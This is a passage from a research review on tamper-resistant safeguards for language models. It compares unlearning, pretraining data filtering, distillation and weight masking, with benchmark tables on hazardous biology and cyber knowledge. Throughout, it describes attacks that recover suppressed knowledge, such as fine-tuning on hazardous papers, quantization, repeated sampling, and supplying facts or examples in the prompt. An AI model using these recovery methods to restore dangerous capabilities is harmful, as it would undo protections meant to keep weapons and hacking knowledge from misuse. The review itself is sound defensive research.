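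The protection also failed quickly, as sixty passages brought NPO with SAM up to 55%. Simulating a larger change to the weights didn't solve this. In a separate experiment, the team made a model forget the Harry Potter books and increased ρ, the size of the simulated change, from 0.01 to 0.1. The model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 35.5 to 23.9. After relearning, it reproduced somewhat less of the books' text than it had with the smaller ρ, but answered slightly more questions about their content.

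### Removing only what is specific to a fact

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that imprecise unlearning causes both the loss of capability and the ease of relearning. A model could become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by forgetting the fact itself, what "capital" means, or how such a sentence usually continues. In a small Llama model, an ordinary unlearning update for this fact weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact.

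An attacker can easily reverse damage to general concepts. These concepts also appear in other text, so fine-tuning on different facts repairs them and makes the supposedly forgotten fact available again. If this is right, a more precise unlearning method should both preserve more capability and resist relearning better.

CIR makes the updates more precise. When a layer learns from a token, the change to its weights is the product of two vectors: the activations entering the layer, and a gradient showing how the layer's output should change. Both vectors consist mostly of features common to many texts. CIR removes these features before it calculates the update:

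1. Run the model on the forget set and record both vectors for each token.
2. Find the average vector and the leading principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the activations and gradients.
4. Multiply what remains to get the weight update.

Suppose an activation has a value of 10 along a direction shared by all sentences about capitals and 1 along a direction specific to France. An ordinary update would mostly change how the model handles capitals in general. CIR removes the shared part, so the update depends on the France-specific part. Sondej and Yang remove 24 principal components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They recompute these components after each pass through the data because the components shift during training.

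They combine this with a loss they call MLP breaking. It resembles representation rerouting but acts on the outputs of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer thought to store most factual knowledge. Training stops as soon as prediction error on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rises by 0.1%.

The main evidence for their theory comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack reversed much of the unlearning done after error on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but the earlier unlearning survived. When they let CIR continue until the error had risen by 1%, resistance hardly improved. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or data. The overall pattern is still the reverse of what TAR showed, since here the damage to general ability came with less resistance.

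Gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered hazardous knowledge by at most one percentage point under the same limit, so Sondej and Yang relaxed it for these two methods, allowing a 3% increase in error. CIR's reduction in the score after relearning was still 80 times that of the better of the two in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. These ratios are less impressive than they seem, because the other methods' reductions were close to zero.

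The task was also easier than the one RMU was designed for. Li and colleagues deliberately unlearned from scientific papers and code without using the WMDP questions. For each test question, Sondej and Yang had a language model write three short sentences stating the answer, and they used those sentences as the forget set. They removed a few hundred facts and estimate that real protection in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more.

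CIR also does not extend easily to refusal or other behaviour. It assumes that common features are irrelevant to what the developer wants to remove. This is reasonable for an obscure fact about a virus, but the features behind a tendency such as deceptiveness may appear in many texts. Sondej and Yang leave this problem to later work.

### Unlearning in the minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues examined where relearning takes effect inside a model. They calculated the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations and tracked how the activations moved along each one. Ordinary unlearning mainly moved them along the dominant components, which account for most of the variation. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor components.

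Their simplified mathematical model treats the network as approximately linear during fine-tuning. The share of an unlearning change that relearning reverses along component *k* is then about

1 − exp(−*a* · σ*ₖ*² · *n*)

where σ*ₖ*² is the variance along that component, *n* is the number of relearning steps and *a* is a constant. Suppose *a* · σ*ₖ*² · *n* is 3 for a dominant component. Relearning reverses 95% of the change along it. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only 3%.

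Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average and the leading principal components from the model's representations before calculating the unlearning loss. Changing the dominant directions then has little effect on the loss, so training mostly changes minor ones. CIR applies a similar filter to the weight updates, so developers can use the two together.

The evaluation follows Deeb and Roger's design, with the attacker making up to 100 passes over the facts available to it. All results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, and each method has separate models for cybersecurity and biology. WMDP scores are the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

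| Method | Cyber model: MMLU | Cyber model: WMDP after relearning | Biology model: MMLU | Biology model: WMDP after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning or attack | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 52.8 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 43.3 | 63.5 | 39.5 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 60.4 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
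| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 65.3 | 28.5 | 64.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 26.4 |

MLP breaking with CIR and MCU lowered MMLU scores by 0.4 points in cybersecurity and 0.6 in biology. Without those additions, it lowered them by 3.3 and 6.4 points, and the models resisted relearning far less. The more resistant models therefore lost less capability.

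CIR restored nearly all of the lost MMLU score and provided most of the resistance, while MCU without CIR helped only a little. Adding MCU to CIR increased resistance somewhat but lowered the MMLU score by about 0.3 points. Adding SAM to CIR worked better than adding MCU in cybersecurity but slightly reduced resistance in biology.

The differences between the best methods are uncertain because the tests were small. The final evaluation used only a fifth of each dataset, or about 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of the 144 biology questions. On the biology test, the 3.3-point advantage from adding MCU amounts to about one question. MCU's results also varied with its settings. The biology score after relearning was 36.7% when MCU removed only two directions, which is worse than CIR without MCU, but between 24% and 26% when it removed between four and 32.

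The result is more convincing because it held across models. Adding MCU to CIR lowered the relearned biology score from 33.3% to 28.1% on Gemma2-9B and from 35.5% to 26.1% on Qwen3-8B, with little change in MMLU. MCU also did best against an attack designed to defeat it, which fine-tunes the unlearned model to restore the original model's activations. Biology knowledge recovered only to 28.0%, compared with 31.8% for CIR alone. This attack requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has one would have no reason to attack the unlearned version, so it is mainly useful as a stress test.

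### The leak-resistant benchmark

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tested six unlearning methods on three models, and none did well at forgetting, resisting recovery and preserving reasoning all at once.

Their benchmark includes indirect questions. A model that has forgotten a person's citizenship might still be able to name the continent where that person was a citizen, which would reveal that some of the knowledge remains. The questions use six patterns of reasoning, such as following a chain of facts or eliminating alternatives. The team also tried to recover forgotten answers in three ways:

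- sampling five answers instead of taking the most likely one
- repeating key words from the question
- quantization, which rounds the model's weights to 4-bit values and can erase the small changes made by unlearning

To measure utility, they used the BBH reasoning tasks and expressed the result as a share of the original model's score.

The clearest contrast came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about real-world facts. PALU, which flattens the model's preferences among its most likely next tokens at the start of a sensitive answer, resisted recovery best. At most 12.9% of the forgotten answers came back, but the model kept only 49.9% of its BBH score. With RMU, the model kept 99.2% of its score, but RMU removed only 22% of the model's correct answers to direct questions, and up to 76.3% of the forgotten answers came back.

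PALU's result is weak evidence that resistance requires such a loss. On Qwen3-14B, the recovery methods restored up to 61.6% of the answers PALU had removed, so its resistance wasn't dependable. A badly damaged model also gives fewer correct answers under any recovery method, as does a model filled with random noise. The paper's figures for how well PALU forgets are also hard to reconcile. The figure for this task is 93% in the discussion, but the detailed results range from −26% to 81% across question types, with 21% for direct questions.

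### Where the disagreement comes from

The benchmark and the more optimistic papers have almost no methods in common. Qian and colleagues did not test SAM, CIR or MCU, and the six methods they did test were not built mainly to withstand fine-tuning. They found that none of the six succeeded at everything, but this doesn't establish a limit on unlearning in general.

RMU appears on both sides, and its results depend heavily on how strongly researchers apply it. Tamirisa's team found that removing hazardous biology with RMU lowered a similar Llama model's MMLU score by 1.5 points, although they left related subjects out of the score. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, RMU lowered the score by 19.6 points. In the leak-resistant benchmark, it had almost no effect on reasoning but also removed little knowledge. A study's reported capability loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how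 much the model forgot.

The negative extra loss in the MCU results also depends on how well the baseline was tuned. A better-tuned baseline would have lost less capability, leaving less for CIR to restore. The more dependable finding is that the resistant models ended up within about half a point of the original on MMLU.

The disagreement over SAM is explained by the strength of relearning. Fan and colleagues used at most 60 passages or three passes over the data in their tests on hazardous biology, and SAM slowed relearning noticeably. Xiao and colleagues used a much longer attack, and NPO with SAM returned to 57.7% on cybersecurity, about the same as the untouched model and no better than NPO alone. SAM seems to delay relearning without preventing it, at least when the underlying unlearning method is imprecise.

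Relearning can't explain the leak-resistant benchmark's pessimistic results, because the benchmark involves no fine-tuning. The CIR and MCU studies tested only a limited form of relearning, in which attackers trained for a long time but on fewer than 200 facts. A serious attacker could train on a large collection of biology papers, as some of TAR's testers did, and neither study shows what would happen then.

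The tests of forgetting differ too. The evaluations of CIR and MCU used multiple-choice questions about the individual facts that had been removed. Qian and colleagues found that some indirect questions drew out knowledge that direct ones missed. A very precise method could be especially vulnerable to this, because it leaves the surrounding knowledge intact. The France example gives some reason for concern, since the update that weakened the fact in English had only 16% as much effect on the Russian version and 4% as much on the Portuguese one. That was an ordinary update without CIR's filter, so it doesn't show how CIR would do, but someone should test whether CIR's effects carry over to other wordings and languages.

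The choice of utility measure may also matter. PALU's loss appeared on BBH, whereas the evidence for CIR and MCU comes from MMLU and WikiText. A model trained with TAR kept most of its MMLU score while its BBH score collapsed. WikiText is more likely than MMLU alone to reveal such a loss, because it measures how well the model predicts ordinary prose. CIR and MCU raised prediction error on WikiText by only 0.1% in the cybersecurity and biology experiments. A model that predicts text almost as well as before probably hasn't lost half its reasoning ability, but testing it on BBH, GSM8K and long written answers would show whether it has.

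The disagreement over unrelated ability therefore seems to come mainly from the difference in methods. Precise unlearning of a few hundred facts can resist substantial relearning with very little loss of unrelated ability. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for an entire hazardous field.

### Resistance and nearby knowledge

There is much less evidence about nearby knowledge. CIR and MCU used harmless biology or computing text in their retain sets, which should help protect that knowledge, but the results are an overall MMLU score and error on general Wikipedia text. Neither measure would show whether the model could still explain, for example, how a virus enters a cell.

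Making unlearning resist relearning could either reduce or increase the damage to a model's other capabilities. Sondej and Yang argue that damaging a model's knowledge of harmless biology makes relearning easier, because an attacker can repair that knowledge with ordinary biology texts and recover the hazardous facts along with it. If they are right, sparing the harmless knowledge would also make the unlearning more resistant. They also found that much of the damage came from the data used for unlearning. Existing forget sets for biology and cybersecurity contain mostly harmless text, and short sentences containing little except the hazardous fact caused much less disruption.

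A capable model may work out a missing fact from the harmless knowledge around it. Indirect questions succeeded in the leak-resistant benchmark, which makes this a practical concern. Preventing it would require removing some of the surrounding knowledge too, and more of it as models get better at reasoning. The two TAR biology models may reflect this trade-off, since the one that suppressed hazardous knowledge more reliably was also worse at harmless biology.

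## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

Unlearning has to separate hazardous knowledge from everything else a model knows. Developers can avoid this difficulty by removing hazardous text from the pre-training data. An attacker must then teach the model the hazardous knowledge from scratch instead of recovering it. Experiments with this approach are the strongest evidence so far against the view that tamper resistance must reduce general capability.

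### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final stage with more scientific papers and worked instructions. The models differed only in their training data, so a difference in ability should come from the filtering or from chance.

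The full filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist flags suspicious documents. The team had a language model extract keywords from papers on hazardous biology, which produced 6,178 terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the next stage, and all others stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, reads each flagged document and estimates whether it contains hazardous knowledge. The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold.

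The team also tried skipping the classifier and removing every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Running both filtering stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. About half of that went to generating synthetic examples to train the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to make up for the text that was removed.

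### The effect on general ability

O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the test of hazardous knowledge. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer separately.

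The table gives the results for both versions, followed by their results on four general tests. PIQA measures common sense about physical objects, and LAMBADA measures how well the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
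| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Mixed: blocklist only, then both stages for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

The mixed filter lowered MMLU by only 0.1 points and raised the average of the four general tests by 1.8. Nearly all of that rise comes from LAMBADA, which is an unstable measure here, so it doesn't show that filtering made the model more capable. When the team checked the same two models separately, the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on LAMBADA, which shrinks the gain from 7 points to about 2. In that check, filtering lowered MMLU by 1.0 points. The mixed filter therefore seems to have lowered general knowledge scores by about a point at most.

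Using the blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Some of this is presumably lost biology knowledge, since MMLU includes virology, medical genetics and two general biology subjects. But these are only four of its 57 subjects, and each would have to fall by about 24 points to explain the whole drop, so some of the loss is probably in other subjects, such as medicine, or due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues plotted scores for biology and the remaining subjects separately, and saw no apparent overall loss outside biology.

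None of these tests requires a long written answer, which is where TAR failed so badly. *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that the research group EleutherAI published with the baseline model, warns that all the models often repeat themselves because nobody has trained them to follow instructions. A hidden collapse like TAR's is still unlikely, because the filtered models learned by predicting ordinary text and nothing in their training pushed them towards useless predictions. A more realistic worry is that the models were too weak to reveal a loss of advanced skills, since the unfiltered one scored only 45% on MMLU.

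### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers on hazardous biology that accompany WMDP, including those the test questions are based on. They made two passes over the papers, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but were still below the unfiltered model's at the end. Circuit breaking, the team's main comparison, failed after a small fraction of this training. It also failed when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, but the same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores.

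The team tested whether an attacker would do better with text the filter had removed. For the same number of tokens, the 80,000 documents that the classifier rated most hazardous restored less of the hazardous knowledge than the scientific papers did.

EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* defines tamper resistance fairly leniently. Filtering counts as tamper-resistant if the model's biology score stays below the unfiltered model's after the attack, and the post says that enough good data would defeat the filtering. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, well under 1% of the more than 15,000 processor-hours used to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

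They argue that data is harder to obtain, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That may overstate the obstacle, because the papers are already published and much of the money went to experts who selected material and wrote questions. It is still unclear how well a less carefully assembled dataset would work.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models with up to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, though larger models needed more computing to recover. As with language models, filtering has little effect on unrelated ability and only delays an attacker, for a time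 that depends on the attacker's resources.

A model can also infer hazardous knowledge from the data that remains after filtering. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines Evo2-7B, a biology model whose developers filtered its training data. The evaluators trained a simple probe on the model's activations with 37 examples, and it predicted influenza virulence 77% better than the same approach did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that Evo2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering. The comparison is weak support for this, since Llama is a general chat model and would do poorly at the task anyway. An unfiltered version of Evo2 would be the right baseline.

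### Knowledge in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one.

This is a serious gap for a downloaded model connected to a search engine. It is less serious when the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. The harder cases are those where the person could find the right papers but couldn't understand or combine them alone.

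The gap also shows why filtering reduces capability so little. The filtered models have lost only a store of facts and can still read and reason about biology. A safeguard that also stopped a model from understanding a virology paper in its prompt would have to impair its general reading ability, or at least its ability to read about biology.

### Adding circuit breakers

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's representations of harmful text, does interfere with reading in this way. The team applied it to filtered and unfiltered models, sometimes together with latent adversarial training. The table uses EleutherAI's published scores.

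| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| No filter, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 50.5% |
| Mixed filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 55.8% |
| Mixed filter, circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Mixed filter, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 30.0% | 23.9% | 43.5% | 55.8% |
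| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% |
| Blocklist only, circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% | 48.0% |

With circuit breaking, the filtered models resisted questions even when the prompt contained the answer. They also became harder to attack with worked examples in the prompt or with changes to their activations. Circuit breaking lowered MMLU scores by 3.4 points with the mixed filter. With the blocklist alone, it lowered MMLU by 3.8 points and HellaSwag by almost 8. Adding latent adversarial training reduced the MMLU loss to 1.3 points with the mixed filter.

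This loss of capability came with little or no improvement in resistance to fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers and also supplied the relevant text in the prompt, every combination of defences failed. On these models, the safeguard that best withstood fine-tuning reduced capability very little, and most of the loss came from protection that an attacker can remove.

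The table also gives a direct estimate of how much extra capability loss tamper resistance causes. Circuit breaking without filtering can serve as the non-resistant baseline, because it suppresses the same knowledge but doesn't survive fine-tuning. The model with the mixed filter scored 1.2 points higher than that baseline on MMLU and 5.3 points higher on HellaSwag, so it lost less capability than the baseline did. A gentler method of suppression would have made a stronger baseline, though.

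O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a filtered model false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. The model learned the real material slightly more slowly on one version of the test, but its biology scores often rose before any attack. They suspect that text resembling biology helped it guess.

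### Why filtering doesn't work for toxicity

Filtering has been much less effective against harmful dispositions, such as a willingness to write abuse or comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models trained by another team, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. A grader scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

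| Attack | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The two models had the same general score, so filtering caused no measurable loss of capability. But it gave no protection against fine-tuning and made the model easier to attack with examples.

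O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a scientific fact because the fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents. Behaviours such as rudeness or compliance require no particular knowledge, so they think a model can assemble them from ordinary language after seeing a few examples. If this is right, filtering can't replace refusal training, and its small effect on capability is little evidence of how much making refusal tamper-resistant would reduce capability.

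### Filtering parts of documents

The Deep Ignorance blocklist discards an entire document because of a few terms, so it also discards harmless knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

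Researchers labelled tokens in a sample of documents using an existing model's internal features, many of which respond to medical content. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

Once medical tokens are identified, there are two ways to filter them. Loss masking keeps them in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each one with a blank marker, which takes away more knowledge but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

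Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same prediction error on medical text as the filtered one. For their largest model, the unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth of the compute to match document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth to match token removal.

The larger figure, 7,000 times, is a rough estimate. In this kind of training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the matching unfiltered model would have only about 22 million parameters, fewer than any model in the main series. The figure also describes how little the model knows before an attack, and an attacker doesn't need 7,000 times the effort to teach it the missing knowledge.

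The fine-tuning tests give a more useful measure of resistance. Rathi and Radford trained each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that point as a model that had undergone RMU, while the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many and the one trained with token removal 13 times as many. The advantage of document filtering is much smaller than in Deep Ignorance, but the two studies used different models, filters, baselines and recovery tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

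The filtered models lost mostly knowledge close to what was removed. They scored close to chance on medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford also tested written answers, which Deep Ignorance did not. Answers to medical questions became far less accurate, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Answers to ordinary instructions were only very slightly worse, though this test used a single training run.

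Developers can choose how much related knowledge to give up. In a series of 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters removed more medical knowledge but made the models worse at everything else. As with unlearning, greater precision reduced the damage. Token filtering preserved more biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge.

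Precise filtering depends on good labels, and even small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more strictly and training a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining data. The developer then spends more on computing instead of losing capability.

Filtered models may also be easier to combine with refusal training than one would expect. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still followed ordinary instructions. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model learned to recognise unfamiliar material, which would be enough to decline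 a whole subject. But it had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so it might not be able to follow a policy that allows one and forbids the other.

Results at these sizes may not carry over to the largest models. Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but the training an attacker needed to undo it also shrank as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt.

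### Suppression during pre-training

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model but doesn't make that knowledge harder to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to do both, also using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. While training a model on a filtered dataset, they regularly added updates that increase the model's prediction error on medical text.

To bring a 1-billion-parameter model to the unfiltered model's prediction error, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as with filtering alone. This result supports Casper and colleagues' suggestion that tamper-resistance training might work better during pre-training than afterwards.

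Stronger suppression made fine-tuning harder, but it also raised the model's prediction error on the text it was meant to keep learning from. This trade-off between resistance and general ability appears when the developer goes beyond withholding information. It became more favourable as the models grew, so a large model might lose little, but the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

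### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering requires a developer to find the hazardous text before training. If a finished model already has the knowledge, the developer can apply unlearning to the model and then use distillation, which trains a new student model to reproduce the original (teacher) model's outputs. The relearning experiments showed that the hazardous knowledge may remain in the teacher's weights after unlearning. But the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, which no longer reveal that knowledge.

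Lee and colleagues tested this on small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), in separate experiments on Korean and English text and on arithmetic. They suppressed an ability in the teacher with one of three methods, including RMU, then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate the teacher. They compared how fast the teacher, the student and a model trained on filtered data relearned the ability. Rathi and Radford cite this work as showing that such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues consider its conclusions similar to their own, but note that it covered models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

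The students trained on the same data as the original models, including text on the ability they were meant to lack. A developer therefore doesn't need to sort the entire training set, which helps considerably when labels are poor. But training the students took as many steps as the original pre-training, so the method adds at least the compute of a second pre-training run, compared with less than 1% of a run for the Deep Ignorance filter.

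Starting the student from a partly randomised copy of the teacher could save computing, since the student would have less to relearn, but some of the hidden knowledge might survive in the weights. More randomisation would make the student more resistant to tampering, but the further training that restores its general ability would take more computing.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

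Another approach trains the model on hazardous text but controls which weights store the resulting knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reserve some of the weights for the unwanted subject. Their method, selective gradient masking, blocks updates to the other weights when the model trains on text labelled as hazardous. The knowledge should then collect in the reserved weights, which the developer can delete before release.

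Confining hazardous knowledge to designated weights could be less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it like any other. Designated weights already specialise in the subject, so they may absorb much of what an unlabelled document teaches. In experiments with two languages, Shilov and colleagues found that very little information from unlabelled documents leaked into the remaining weights.

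They also removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia. In both settings, for the same loss of unwanted ability, the method preserved more of the wanted ability than data filtering did. It withstood adversarial fine-tuning, unlike conventional unlearning.

The researchers acknowledge that a model trained this way needs more computing to reach the same general ability, so with a fixed amount of computing it would be somewhat less capable. Whether this appears as an alignment tax therefore depends on the comparison. A study that gives both models the same computing will find a loss of capability, while one that trains both to the same ability will find that this method needs more computing.

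A developer pays for extra computing once, and everyone who uses the model benefits from the ability it restores. But no amount of computing will restore knowledge closely related to the hazardous material if the safeguard depends on the model not having it, so a vaccine researcher would notice that loss in any version of the model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial example of this approach under less controlled conditions. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model, in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks and said it would publish the weights by 4 November.

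According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed this material from both its training text and its reinforcement learning tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. In an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Moonshot said the model kept its general programming ability.

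Filtering made the model fail about twice as many of the tasks, but it still succeeded at four out of five. By Moonshot's account, it was still better at hacking than the previous version. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between facts and broader abilities. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and debugging one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. A filter strict enough to bring the score near zero would probably have made the model worse at ordinary programming.

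The case is also a doubtful test of pre-training filters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, built on the same base. If so, the filtering affected mainly the later training, and the base model would have kept whatever it had already learned about cyberattacks.

Moonshot's account was a launch announcement, not a technical report. Maier quotes a score of 65.7% for the released model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks. To measure the alignment tax, someone would have to run the same test on the version that scored 90.5% at hacking. Tamper resistance could be measured by fine-tuning the released model on the missing material and recording how quickly it regained the lost 9.5 points.

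## Comparing the methods on the same models

Most of the capability losses described so far come from separate studies, which used different models, tests and attacks. A few teams have applied many safeguards to the same starting model and run the same tests on each result, which makes the losses easier to compare. If tamper resistance necessarily reduces capability, the most resistant models in these comparisons should be among those that lost the most. The comparisons cover only changes to finished models, not filtering of pre-training data.

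### Eight unlearning methods on one model

Che and colleagues used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method used the same forget set of 1,600 passages, and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages to preserve other abilities. The methods were gradient difference, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, representation noising, rerouting, TAR, ELM and PB&J. ELM trains the model to respond like someone who knows nothing about the subject. PB&J removes from the model's activations directions that matter for hazardous text but little for ordinary text.

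The team then attacked every model in eleven ways, five through prompts and six through tampering. The table lists the methods from smallest to largest overall capability loss. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 7.8 | 70% | 71% | 0.00 |
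| PB&J | 63% | 7.8 | 31% | 64% | 0.85 |
| Rerouting | 61% | 7.6 | 26% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 59% | 7.6 | 24% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 60% | 7.1 | 32% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 59% | 7.1 | 29% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 59% | 6.8 | 26% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Gradient difference | 52% | 1.3 | 25% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 54% | 1.2 | 28% | 36% | 0.09 |

Rerouting lowered the model's MMLU score by 3 points and barely lowered its MT-Bench score, but tampering restored nearly all of the biology knowledge. Gradient difference ruined the model's writing about as thoroughly as TAR did, and tampering still brought its biology score back to 67%. Only TAR kept the biology score well below the original model's after tampering.

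Resistance to tampering varied much less among the six methods that left the model able to write properly. RMU reduced capability the most of the six and resisted best, but representation noising reduced it almost as much and the knowledge still came back to 65% after tampering. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't improve resistance, as the knowledge came back to 64%, compared with 57% for RMU alone.

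For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised the biology score by more than 25 points. TAR withstood most of the fine-tuning attacks, but these were all small. Heavier attacks in the 2024 audit of TAR raised biology scores above 60%, so the 36% in the table overstates how well TAR would resist a determined attacker.

### How the unlearning score treats rerouting and TAR

The last column of the table is the combined metric that Che and colleagues use to rank the methods. Its capability part is one quarter MMLU, one quarter AGIEval and one half MT-Bench, with every test on a scale from 0 to 1. AGIEval scores were 0.41 for the original model, 0.44 after rerouting and 0.31 after TAR, so the capability measure comes to:

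- Original: ¼ × 0.64 + ¼ × 0.41 + ½ × 0.78 = 0.6525
- Rerouting: ¼ × 0.61 + ¼ × 0.44 + ½ × 0.76 = 0.6425
- TAR: ¼ × 0.54 + ¼ × 0.31 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.2725

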